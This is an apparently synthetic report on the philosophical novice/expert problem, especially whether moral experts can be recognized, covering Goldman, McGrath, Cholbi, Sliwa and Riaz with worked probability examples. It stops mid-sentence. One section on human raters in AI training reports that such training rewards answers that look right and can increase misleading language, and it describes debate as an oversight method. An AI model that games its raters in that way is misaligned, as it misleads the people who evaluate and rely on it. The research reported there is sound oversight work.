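# Recognizing experts in fields where no outside check exists

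## What an outside check is and why novices need one

The novice/expert problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, is how someone who knows little about a field can tell which of the people who claim to know it deserve belief. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The problem is also an everyday one, since few people can judge for themselves whether a bridge is safe or a drug works. Often they can judge the experts by results, as when someone who knows no engineering sees whether a bridge stands or falls. In ethics, art criticism and some speculative subjects, it is unclear that any such result exists, and several philosophers have concluded that outsiders to those fields cannot find the experts at all.

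In this report, a *novice* is someone who cannot judge a field's claims directly and must decide whom to trust. A *pretender* passes for an expert, sincerely or not, but is no more reliable than a novice. An *outside check*, which philosophers also call an independent check, is a way of testing an expert's claims without relying on the judgment being tested. In an eye examination, for example, everyone else in the room can check the patient's answers because they can see the letters themselves.

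### Two experts and a novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. He pictured a novice facing two people who both claim expertise and who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none that he trusts enough to use, and this condition is what makes the case hard. A scientist sizing up a colleague can compare the colleague's answers with her own, a method that the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a crane collapsed has nothing to compare. With two eyewitnesses the juror would be better off, because he could find out whether each was at the scene and how well each can see. Goldman wanted to know whether anything similar is possible when the witness's claim rests on learning instead of eyesight. He listed five sources of evidence:

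1. The novice can listen to the experts argue, and notice who answers objections and who leaves them standing.
2. He can find out how many other experts agree with each side.
3. He can ask what "meta-experts", people who assess experts, think of the two, and degrees and licences count as assessments of this kind.
4. He can look for interests and biases, such as a fee, that might bend an expert's testimony.
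5. He can look up each expert's track record, meaning how often past answers turned out to be right.

Goldman thought the track record might be the best of the five, but a novice who cannot judge claims in the field presumably cannot score the expert's past claims either. He solves this by distinguishing *esoteric* statements, whose truth only experts can assess, from *exoteric* ones, whose truth a novice can assess too. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. A novice who sees the same person get such statements right again and again can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Luck is a poor explanation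 when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands and the patient recovers.

A few experts verified in this way can help novices identify more experts. They train others, who probably acquire similar knowledge, and they can vouch for people they never taught. Goldman acknowledged that this does not help every novice. For example, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses' past successes.

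### Existence, acquisition, recognition

When people argue about expertise, they often confuse three questions: whether a field has experts, whether anyone can become one through practice, and whether outsiders can tell who the experts are.

Goldman defined an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a field, more than the great majority of people hold, and has the skill to answer new questions correctly. Reputation is not part of this definition. Grundmann, in *Experts*, prefers to define experts by their evidence and reasoning ability, with a minimum level of competence, but he also distinguishes being an expert from seeming one. An unrecognized genius is still an expert, even though nobody can identify them as one. Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, was never an expert in it, whatever his contemporaries thought, because the shape of a skull does not reveal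 a personality.

Some definitions assume, without argument, that experts can be identified by their results. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* adopts the psychologist Fernand Gobet's definition of an expert as somebody whose results are "vastly superior" to those of most people. This definition suits chess, where results can be measured. Applied to ethics, it would make a lack of measurable results look like a lack of experts, when there may be experts whose results nobody can measure.

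Acquiring expertise is a separate matter, since a subject might contain truths that a few gifted people can see even if practice improves no one else. The claim that skill grows only where people get feedback is about acquisition. Michael Cholbi's argument, the best known about moral experts, concerns only whether experts can be recognized. As Nguyen points out in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Cholbi grants that moral experts can exist and even that they can identify one another. Recognition also has to cover individual judgments, because real experts go wrong. Grundmann cites Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS.

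### Outcomes, proofs and agreement

An outcome counts as an outside check when people without the skill can interpret it and it bears on the expert's claim. In Nguyen's simplest case, a novice tests a self-described axe-thrower by handing over an axe and pointing to a target. An outsider cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust her profession and therefore the licence it gave her. The second condition is easier to overlook. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that brake pads that work well show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

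A proof can check a claim without waiting for events, because it breaks the claim into steps that can be verified now. It serves as an outside check if verifying the steps takes less skill than finding them, or a different skill, such as following fixed rules that a machine could also follow. If only members of the field can tell whether a step holds, accepting the proof still relies on the judgment being tested. Nguyen admits that he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage, so he cannot use a printed proof as a check. An expert may also have no proof to offer. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whom Grundmann counts as an expert, grasped the correct solutions to many problems without having proofs of them.

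Agreement needs independence, and Goldman worked out how much. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. The weight of this evidence is a ratio: the chance that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if H were false. Take 0.8 and 0.2 as an illustration. The ratio is 4, and a novice who began at even odds should now think H 80 percent likely. Then expert Y agrees. If Y is equally reliable and came to the view separately, the ratios multiply to 16 and the novice should move to about 94 percent. If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X believes, Y would have agreed whether or not H was true, and the novice should stay at 80. In general Y's agreement adds something only if

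P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

Y can fail this condition without being a clone. Someone who follows X 40 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, also adds nothing. Y can meet the condition while learning from X, for instance by looking for flaws in X's reasons that X missed and finding no real ones. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have objected to a false claim. Two judges who have never met can both fail to object if they had the same teacher.

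### Why the other evidence leans on results

Both sides of the inequality refer to whether H is true, so a novice who wants to use agreement as evidence needs some reason to think that the judges' opinions depend on the truth. The novice needs a similar reason to use the other items on Goldman's list.

Debates show most plainly why novices need an outside check. Grundmann describes a German television programme of January 2019 on whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars harm health. A chest specialist spoke quickly and forcefully, an epidemiologist awkwardly cited numbers and studies, and the audience did not know what to think. The epidemiologist was the one who did research on the subject, and the great majority of specialists agreed with him. Goldman had already warned that a polished performance does not show mastery of the subject. To judge experts by their debates, a novice would need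 to know that people who win debates in that field tend to be right, and he cannot learn that by listening to more debates.

Credentials reflect the certifiers' opinions, so their worth depends on how reliable the certifiers are; even astrologers could license one another. Evidence of bias is more useful on its own and often easier to get. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. That difference is a good reason to be suspicious of company-sponsored studies. But an unbiased person may still be incompetent, so Grundmann treats bias only as evidence against expertise.

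Grundmann argues that laypeople should start from trust in science as an institution that selects its members through training, open competition and criticism, and then follow the consensus among those members. He objects that track records are of little use in history, mathematics or philosophy, which do not make predictions, and that laypeople often cannot interpret the results even in sciences that do. His approach covers more fields than track records do, but a layperson needs some reason to believe that such a procedure selects for truth. In physics, working technology provides that reason. For a field that has seminars and peer review but no technology, Grundmann assumes much of what a doubter would want to know.

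Levy is more pessimistic, including about track records. He argues that applying any of the five criteria to a live dispute takes the expertise that the novice lacks. A novice can't dismiss a consensus as groupthink, or defend it, without knowing how far scientists in that field ought to defer to one another, which varies between subfields. Scoring the advice on COVID lockdowns requires weighing deaths prevented against economic and psychological harm, which the experts themselves dispute. In his view, people do use the criteria, but only to extend trust they already have, as when someone who trusts the universities trusts the people with degrees from them. The criteria cannot supply the initial trust, and they don't help a person who starts out trusting the wrong institutions.

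Levy's argument is convincing about disputes that last, but less so about expertise in general. He accepts that some track records are easy for anyone to read, and remarks that disputes tend not to last where such records exist. The lasting disputes are therefore the ones that an outside check has not settled, and they provide little evidence of how often such checks succeed. His argument does not undermine the eclipse example. How well novices do in practice is a separate question, and Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) report in *Non experts* that there is not yet a systematic empirical account of how novices choose the experts they trust.

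### Impossible feedback and uncollected feedback

A field may lack a usable check because none could exist, or because nobody has waited for it, paid for it or written it down. Nguyen's terms help distinguish these cases. He calls a field *obvious* if an average adult can read the results of some test of its experts, and *subtle* if non-experts have no such test. A subtle field can still be checked through a related field. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs. A subtle field with no such connection is also *isolated*, which makes it a "cognitive island", where only experts can evaluate experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely candidates, though he does not try to prove that they qualify. He suggests the name "cognitive swamp" for fields where checks exist but are so difficult and obscure that the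 field behaves like an island for a time, as high-end finance did before the mortgage crash.

A field can lack an outside check for several reasons. Feedback on the Santa Fe eclipse is merely slow. Feedback on whether mechanics replace brake pads too early is hard to get because, as Levy notes, it would require a large sample of drivers randomly assigned to mechanics. A hospital that never follows up its patients could collect feedback but doesn't. Sometimes the data exist but don't settle the question, even for mortality, which is about as easy to measure as any outcome. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths across the OECD countries, but also evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions.

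Money, patience and record-keeping can help when an expert's claims are hard to check, but not when no outside check exists. One way to tell these situations apart is to try to describe an observation that would show a novice that the expert had been wrong. A critic's prediction that orchestras will still play a symphony in fifty years can eventually be checked, but calling the symphony profound may not be a checkable claim. Many cases lie between the two. Martire, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, distinguish "show-it" from "know-it" performances, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are, and propose the distinction as a guide to when laypeople need to take more care. They focus on the courtroom, where poor evaluation of experts contributes to wrongful convictions.

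### Human raters as novices

Training an AI model on human ratings puts the rater in the novice's place. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. As *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the method assumes that people can often recognize a good answer even when they could not write a formula for one. They can do this for a polite email, but when an answer lies beyond their knowledge, they can judge only how it looks, so training rewards answers that look right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after such training, the share of a model's answers with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent, and on one of the benchmarks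 all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked also became more frequent. Developers can replace the rater with an outside check, rewarding the model only when a program verifies its answer, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that this suits little beyond easily verified mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes, if people cannot compute the answer themselves, it is unclear how they could train a model to compute it or check that it does. One proposal deliberately recreates Goldman's scene by having two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. In experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges did better with two such rivals than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and many of the human judges' mistakes came from single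 advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

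## The view that moral experts cannot be recognized

Nguyen thinks morality is one of the fields most likely to be cognitive islands, and the philosopher Sarah McGrath has made the case in most detail. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), she granted that some people may be much better than others at answering moral questions, but argued that, as things stand, nobody can tell who they are. In papers from 2009 and 2011, she asked why people feel uneasy about taking their moral views from others, and what this unease implies about whether there are moral facts.

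McGrath's subject is *pure moral deference*, which means adopting another person's moral view only because that person seems to have better moral judgment. She explained the idea to Pierson and Gibert in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. Her example is a man who knows all the facts about factory farming and thinks eating meat is fine, but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is wrong. She also describes two cases that are not pure deference, and she finds neither odd. A student who accepts a history professor's opinion about which Nazi was the worst is relying on the professor's knowledge of what each of them did. Someone who asks a passing stranger to settle a quarrel wants a judge with no stake in it.

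### Calibrating an adviser

McGrath compares moral advisers with weather apps. If one app predicts rain in the next half hour and another does not, a user who knows no meteorology can go outside and see which was right. Similarly, cobblers may have different theories of shoemaking, but customers can see whose shoes last. The philosophers Peter Singer, a utilitarian who judges actions by their consequences, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, also differ in both their theories and their answers to moral questions. McGrath asks what a listener could use in place of the weather to find out which of them is more reliable, and she finds only the listener's own moral judgment, which is not an independent check.

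In its strongest form, the argument has six steps:

1. To find out from results whether someone is reliable, a novice must compare that person's answers with something that shows which answers are right.
2. This comparison is an outside check only if the novice can make it without relying on the kind of judgment under test.
3. On contested moral questions, only other moral judgments can show which answers are right.
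4. So a novice has no outside check on a moral adviser.
5. Other marks of expertise, such as degrees, reputation and consensus, are useful only if someone has checked the experts by results or if the experts have converged, and in ethics neither has happened.
6. So novices cannot at present identify the experts on contested moral questions.

The third step is the most open to challenge, because moral advice does have results. Suppose an adviser tells a woman to be honest with her dying father about his prognosis, and he spends his last month frightened but puts his affairs in order. Anyone can observe what happened, but whether it was a good outcome is another moral question, and people who disagreed about the advice will probably disagree about that too. Passengers and pilots agree on where the plane should land, but people dispute even the ends of acting morally, as Bina, Bonicalzi and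 Croce point out in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*.

Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that physics has no experts, so why should a clash between moral theories matter for moral expertise? Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, answers that rival physical theories can agree about the observations. The nearest thing to an observation in ethics is a judgment about a case, such as that a doctor may help a terminally ill patient to die, and such judgments are what people ask moral experts about.

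The fifth step also needs defending, because philosophers have proposed credentials for moral experts. Singer's list includes logical reasoning, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant facts and time to think. McGrath objects that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Professors who meet every item far better than those undergraduates still disagree with each other, so at least some of them are wrong. Good conduct is no better as a credential. Ethicists are more likely than other people to believe in giving to charity but do not give more, and McGrath compares them to doctors who smoke, whose medical knowledge nobody doubts. Even if Singer lived strictly by his principles, one could still wonder whether they were true.

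Philosophers are more confident. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost a hundred countries, in which a vast majority believed in moral expertise. Almost half thought that philosophers had both superior analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions. But these are would-be experts' opinions of their own profession, and a novice is no better able to check those opinions than to check their moral advice.

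Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals and John Stuart Mill on the rights of women, and both were utilitarians. When Pierson and Gibert asked whether this track record was evidence that today's utilitarians are moral experts, McGrath agreed that it counted in the utilitarians' favour, though she wanted to compare the records of other schools. However, the record is evidence only for people who accept the present view of animals and women. Using it means checking old moral judgments against newer ones, which does not satisfy the second step.

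### Twenty forecasts and twenty pieces of advice

An illustrative calculation shows how much the missing outcomes matter. Suppose that true experts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time and pretenders 50 percent, as if by tossing a coin. A forecaster makes 20 predictions and gets 16 right. The weight of this record, measured as Goldman measures agreement, is its probability for an expert divided by its probability for a pretender:

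(0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 47.

The record is therefore about 47 times as likely if the person is an expert as if they are not. A novice who started at even odds should now be about 98 percent sure that the person is an expert. Even a novice who thought only one such person in a hundred was an expert should now put the chance at about 32 percent.

Next, a moral adviser answers 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The novice never learns the right answers and considers "yes" and "no" equally likely to be correct. An expert will then say "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as a pretender. The ratio is therefore 1 for each answer, and it is still 1 after 20 answers or 40. The adviser may be just as reliable as the forecaster, but the novice has no evidence of it.

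Real people have moral opinions, so suppose instead that the novice leans one way on each question and is 70 percent confident. He then expects an expert to agree with him 62 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and a pretender still 50 percent. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the adviser is an expert by 1.24, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.76, so he will come to regard people who share his views as experts. McGrath (2023), summarizing her book *Moral Knowledge*, writes that the people we credit with an unusually accurate sense of right and wrong are mostly people who agree with us.

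The method works if his leanings are sound. But if they are right only 30 percent of the time, a true expert will agree with him on about 8 questions out of 20, and he will calculate odds of nearly 5 to 1 against her being an expert. He would calculate odds of 74 to 1 in favour of a flatterer who agreed with him on all 20.

### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi turned this difficulty into a dilemma in 2007. A novice who can tell whether moral advice is correct does not need the adviser, and a novice who cannot tell has no way of finding out whether the adviser is an expert. Cholbi concluded that this problem was insurmountable. He called it the "credentials problem", a name he took from Scott LaBarge, who had written about Socrates and moral expertise in 2005.

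Most fields escape the dilemma because grading an answer takes a different ability from producing one. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can learn which of his friends has a good one by noticing who gets to the stadium without getting lost. But Pierson and Gibert suggested to McGrath that the people best able to choose a moral adviser are those who need one least, and that people with poor judgment will choose advisers who share their mistakes. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, gives an example of how this could happen. A man knows that he is bad at noticing sexism and that a colleague is good at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own, the beliefs he uses to do so may be sexist, so he would do better to take her word for it. But the man in this example already knows that his colleague is reliable, and the credentials problem is how he could have found that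 out.

The dilemma goes too far if it implies that novices cannot judge moral advice at all. Cholbi himself now allows that a novice can distrust an adviser who gives inconsistent answers, cannot explain why similar cases deserve different treatment, or has no reply to simple objections. He also admits that defenders of rival theories can pass these tests equally well. The tests would therefore help novices rule out some pretenders but not identify the expert among the remaining candidates.

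They might also exclude a real expert. Some philosophers, known as particularists, think there are no sound moral principles and that a wise person simply sees what matters in each case. If they are right, the best judges may be unable to give a general reason for their verdicts. Other experts would find their advice reliable, but a novice could not easily tell them from people making it up. Cholbi leaves open whether this is a problem for particularism or for moral expertise.

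A novice may still have other ways to grade answers to a moral problem they cannot solve, and several philosophers have replied to the dilemma by looking for moral evidence that such a novice can assess.

### Disagreement among apparent equals

In 2008 McGrath used the claim about recognition to support a more ambitious conclusion, that people's beliefs about hotly debated moral questions are not knowledge. Her argument, which Lackey sets out, has two premises:

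1. On these questions, other people deny what one believes, and one has no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that one is mistaken oneself.
2. A belief in that position is not knowledge.

The test in the first premise comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Disagreement alone does not meet it. Many people reject evolution, but someone who accepts it can cite the near-consensus of biologists as a reason to think the other side is mistaken. Someone with a disputed moral view could do the same if recognizable moral experts agreed with it. McGrath rules this out because there is no check that is, in her words, "not itself subject to significant controversy", and because moral philosophers still disagree after long study. People admired for their wisdom don't help either, since different cultures admire people who disagree with one another.

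Disagreement itself also makes experts harder to recognize. Lackey observes that where people disagree this widely, they often disagree just as much about related questions and about who the experts are. A novice might try to choose between Singer and Korsgaard by asking which of them understands human interests better, or whose admirers are wiser, but is likely to run into the same dispute.

However, Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, points out that people who cannot identify moral experts may still have reason to suspect that their opponents are wrong. King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, had already argued that McGrath's first premise lacked support and was probably false. One of his cases was the campaign against slavery. The abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' moral judgment, as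 McGrath conceded. No outside check shows that money distorts moral judgment in particular, but Sherman notes that it is known to distort judgment about other things.

McGrath responded by asking whether there is any controversy today in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively offers two, over same-sex marriage and over equality between men and women. If everyone's moral opinion deserves equal weight, he adds, her position would require him to suspend judgment about abortion and physician-assisted suicide, on which respondents to a 2014 Gallup poll of Americans were closely divided. The position seems to recommend humility, but it would also require him to become highly confident that human cloning is wrong, because a large majority of respondents thought so. He himself doubts that there is anything inherently wrong with it.

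The abolitionist case is a stronger objection to the argument about knowledge than to the argument about recognition. The argument about knowledge requires both sides to be equally suspect, and sometimes they are not. But evidence of bias can only count against someone's expertise, as Grundmann says of bias in general. A novice in 1800 would have had good reason to discount everyone with money in the slave trade, but would still have had to choose among the people who were left.

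### Existence, hard cases and degrees of evidence

If expertise requires knowledge, and disagreement destroys knowledge, then there are no experts on disputed moral questions. Lackey shows how to resist this inference. A doctor might doubt her diagnoses too much to believe them, and so not know they are true, but her patients could still rely on her if they were almost always right. Similarly, one side in a moral dispute may reliably give correct advice, whatever the other side thinks. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, denies that philosophers are moral experts, but he rejects both disagreement and the lack of a clear way to identify experts as reasons for denying it.

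There is also some reason to think that people differ in moral ability. Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, starts from the platitude that children should defer to their parents or elders about right and wrong. Presumably the elders have learned more, and it would be strange if the gap closed on the day a child came of age. He then imagines a man who asks his friend Gina, a model of generosity, whether generosity requires him to pay a poor cousin's hotel bill. Sreenivasan sees nothing wrong with the man simply taking her word. But he stipulates that the man already knows how reliable Gina is, so the example supports deferring to a recognized expert without showing how to recognize one.

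The argument is also about hard questions, and McGrath's 2008 paper concerns those that are hotly contested in applied ethics and in the wider culture. Cholbi thinks simpler moral knowledge is widespread, and that few people are unaware of the presumption against deceiving or injuring others. A novice can therefore dismiss an adviser who recommends cruelty for fun. But if pretenders answer the easy questions as well as experts do, right answers to those questions have a ratio of 1, like the unscored advice in the example, and a novice can't use them to tell who is reliable about abortion.

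McGrath no longer thinks that novices have no evidence at all on hard moral questions. She told Pierson and Gibert that ethics differs from other fields in degree, not in kind. If immoral policies tend to make things go worse, for example, unrest in a society is some evidence that the society is unjust. In *Moral Knowledge* she argues that observation can count for or against a moral belief. A woman who believes that a practice is seriously wrong might reasonably become less sure after learning that a neighbour she considers a good person regularly engages in it. Phillips (2020), in a review of the book, finds this persuasive but notes that the observation bears on the practice only through an assumption about the neighbour's character, which is itself a moral judgment. Such evidence can help someone whose moral beliefs are already mostly sound, but it can mislead someone whose beliefs are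 not. McGrath herself notes that when a whole society accepts a wrong, otherwise decent people take part in it, and their example makes it look permissible.

The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that, on contested moral questions, a novice currently cannot check an adviser without relying on moral judgment. It does not show that there are no moral experts, that nobody can have evidence about who they are, or that the situation could never change. McGrath thinks that if moral theorists made a breakthrough and came to agree, people might say that they could tell who the experts were. By Goldman's test of agreement, whether those people were right would depend on whether the theorists would have disagreed had the new theory been false.

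### Moral realism and the discomfort with deference

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) asks why, if there are such facts, it seems odd to learn them from experts. Nobody minds if a man believes that Tartu is in Estonia because a geographer told him so. People do find it strange if he believes that eating meat is permissible only because a moral expert told him so. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* reconstructs the puzzle as an argument against realism:

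1. If moral realism is true, some people are experts on morality.
2. If some people are, taking their word should seem no odder than taking a geographer's.
3. Taking a moral expert's word does seem odder.
4. So moral realism is false.

The first premise assumes that if moral facts are, in McGrath's phrase, "deep and unobvious", some people should be better placed than others to discover them. McGrath mainly wanted to show how difficult the puzzle is. She did not claim to have refuted realism, and she endorsed one response to the puzzle as the most promising.

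Anti-realists, who deny that there are such facts, seem able to explain the third premise more easily. According to relativists, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the values of a person or culture, so someone with different values is a poor guide to what one should believe. According to emotivists, a person who calls abortion wrong is expressing disapproval, much as a baseball fan does by booing the Yankees, and it would make no sense to ask an expert which team to boo. Expressivists, their modern successors, hold that moral judgments express plans or similar attitudes. This suggests another explanation, which is that a listener can adopt a belief from what someone says but perhaps cannot acquire a concern for animals in the same way.

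McGrath has come to doubt these explanations. Ordinary people feel the unease she wants to explain, so it should depend on what they think morality is like, whether or not they are right. Most people argue about abortion as if there were a correct answer. Modern anti-realists also work hard to explain why moral talk so closely resembles talk about facts, and the better they succeed, the less reason there is for deference to seem odd. As for concern, McGrath thinks it normally follows belief. Someone who realizes that he owes a colleague more respect then changes his attitude, and he could do the same after learning it from another person.

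*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* adds that the puzzle affects some views that reject realism. Korsgaard, for example, derives morality from commitments that every agent must have. On her view, the answers to moral questions do not depend on whom one asks, and some people should be better than others at working them out, so she too has to explain why deferring to those people seems odd.

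The recognition problem gives realists a way to reject the second premise. Suppose a patient knew that some of the people in white coats were doctors but could not tell which. He would be right to hesitate before taking their advice, but nobody would conclude that there are no medical facts. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* similarly argues that people are suspicious of moral deference because they are suspicious of deferring to someone who is in no better position than they are. If nobody can identify the moral experts, people understandably treat one another as equals.

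This does not account for all of the discomfort, because the man who gave up meat on his wife's word would still seem odd if she were known to be reliable. McGrath offers two further reasons for the discomfort, both compatible with realism. Someone who defers usually cannot explain why the view is true, though we expect people to be able to give reasons for their moral opinions. He also falls short of the ideal of doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Sreenivasan, by contrast, denies that there is any good objection to accepting moral advice from someone who knows. Because the discomfort has several possible explanations, it is weak evidence against moral facts. But a realist who relies on the recognition problem has to accept that some people may know the answers to hard moral questions while the people who need those answers cannot tell whom to ask.

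## The view that moral experts can be recognized indirectly

People nevertheless often ask one another for moral advice, and they seem to choose their advisers with some care. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, describes a couple whose families have both offered money for their wedding. The couple know that the groom's richer parents would happily pay more, but not whether it would be fair to ask them, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. This seems perfectly ordinary. If McGrath is right that novices have no outside check on a moral adviser, either the couple have no good reason to trust their friend or their reason does not depend on such a check. Several philosophers think that people in the couple's position do have good reasons, but disagree about what they are.

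### Trusting a friend as much as oneself

Sliwa objects that the demand for an outside check rules out too much. Someone who has no outside check on a friend's moral judgment has none on her own either, so the lack of one gives her no reason to prefer her own opinion. The demand would also rule out other kinds of knowledge. She can assess another person's eyesight only by using her own senses, and a mathematician only by using mathematical reasoning, her own or that of people she trusts. Yet nobody concludes that eyewitnesses and mathematicians are unworthy of belief.

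Sliwa also thinks McGrath has the wrong test in mind. To choose a doctor for a headache, patients need a reason to think she is reliable about headaches. They do not test her by asking how to cure cancer, a controversial question whose answer no one can mark. People can have similar reasons to trust a moral adviser, who may have nothing to gain, may have judged well before, may have given sensible answers to related questions, or may have had more practice. Sliwa compares noticing unfairness to reading an X-ray, and suggests that someone with many siblings may be better at noticing it than an only child, although a large family does not guarantee this.

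The comparison with eyesight is weaker than it looks. Someone who checks another person's eyesight uses a different pair of eyes, and people with normal sight nearly always agree about the letters on a chart. People agree almost as widely that one should save a drowning child, but they don't agree about abortion, so comparing two people's judgments about it may leave both judgments in doubt. A sceptic can also accept that a friend's moral judgment is no worse than their own and distrust both. McGrath came close to this position in 2008, when she denied that people's beliefs about hotly debated moral questions are knowledge.

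Sliwa herself advises against taking a friend's word on contested questions. Her example is a woman who decides that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend says so. If she had asked a different friend, equally thoughtful and well informed, she might have reached the opposite view. The owner of a painting that might be a Monet is in the same position when distinguished experts disagree about it. He can't simply believe one of them, but he need not conclude that there are no art experts. Sliwa and McGrath therefore disagree less than they seem to. Sliwa defends trust on everyday questions, such as whether a group of girls is teasing a classmate or bullying her, while McGrath doubts that anyone can identify the experts on contested ones. It remains unclear whether good judgment about everyday questions is evidence of good judgment about contested ones.

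### Judging advice by what happens to people who take it

The philosopher Riaz tries to supply the outside check that McGrath thinks is missing. When people act on moral advice, their lives sometimes improve or get worse. If nothing else important changed in the same period, and common knowledge about how lives go links the change to the advice, Riaz counts the change as evidence about whether the advice was correct. If a high proportion of an adviser's advice proves correct, the best explanation is that she has moral knowledge. The novice needs some moral judgment to use this evidence, but less than he would need to work out the advice himself. If so, Riaz has an answer to Cholbi's dilemma, in which anyone able to assess moral advice doesn't need it.

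Suppose an elder in a village tells a man to stop hiding his debts from his wife, and a year later the couple quarrel less and have begun to repay the money. A neighbour who had no idea what the man should do can still see that the household is better off. Riaz has in mind communities like this, where acquaintances know a good deal about each other's lives.

The method works less well when the right action does not benefit the person who takes it, and Riaz acknowledges that moral good and personal good often diverge. If the elder had told a factory owner to conceal a dangerous defect, and the owner had prospered, the neighbour would have counted this in the elder's favour. The neighbour could also consider the customers, but he would need more than elementary moral judgment to weigh their injuries against the workers' jobs. An adviser whose clients do well may also understand people without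 knowing much about morality. And in ordinary life, things other than the advice change too, and nobody knows how the same person would have fared without it.

These difficulties are worst on the questions McGrath had in mind. A woman who gives up meat on someone's advice may notice little change in her own life. The advice may matter a great deal to animals, but how much their interests count is part of the dispute. Riaz complains that sceptics give no argument for restricting the demand for an outside check to hard cases. One reason for the restriction is that people need experts most when a question is hard.

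### Convincing explanations and moral theories

Perhaps novices should assess the reasons advisers give, as well as the results. Julia Driver thinks people can recognize moral experts the way they recognize good critics, by how convincing they find their explanations. Someone who did not notice that a joke had humiliated a guest may see it at once when a friend explains why, because following an explanation often takes less skill than finding it.

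However, a convincing explanation may show a different skill from the one the novice needs. Driver (2014), in *Moral Expertise*, distinguishes expertise in judging, acting and analysing, and notes that someone can have one kind without the others. She compares morality to language, where a fluent speaker may be unable to state the rules of grammar. She also thinks experts often judge automatically. If so, some of the best moral judges may explain themselves badly, while someone with poor judgment may argue well. The audience of the German television debate on diesel fumes had the same difficulty in judging between the awkward epidemiologist and his forceful opponent.

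Cholbi thinks that a moral expert must have more moral knowledge than most people, and that others must have good reason to trust her advice. He thinks she can't meet either condition without knowing the correct moral theory. The philosopher Dien Ho had objected that people settle many moral disputes without any theory, by reasoning from judgments they already share. Cholbi agrees, but replies that people look for an expert when this method has failed, for example because they face an entirely new situation or can't reconcile their views of two similar cases. To help them, an expert has to explain why an answer is right. People expect a moral theory to justify its verdicts, whereas a scientist may be content with a theory that predicts the observations.

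An adviser who gives her reasons is more useful to a novice than one who gives only verdicts. He can apply the reasons to his next decision, and notice if she abandons them when they become inconvenient. But Cholbi's requirement also makes experts harder to recognize, because it implies that only people who hold the correct moral theory, whether that is utilitarianism, Kantianism or another, can be moral experts. A novice may be able to tell that an adviser has a carefully developed theory, but that isn't evidence that the theory is correct.

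### How far a little competence goes

Sliwa, Riaz and Driver all rely on the novice's having some moral competence. A general version of the earlier calculation about 20 pieces of advice gives an idea of how much this helps. *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* defines a moral expert as someone more likely than a non-expert to be right about moral matters. Suppose, then, that a novice and an adviser answer the same yes-or-no questions. The novice is right with probability *r* and the adviser with probability *e*, and neither one's mistakes depend on the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

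P(agree) = *er* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*).

As before, agreement tells the novice nothing if he is only guessing (*r* = 0.5). If he is right 70 percent of the time, an expert who is right 90 percent of the time agrees with him on 66 percent of questions (0.63 + 0.03), compared with 50 percent for an adviser who guesses. The expert will therefore agree with him on about 13 questions out of 20. The weight of that record is

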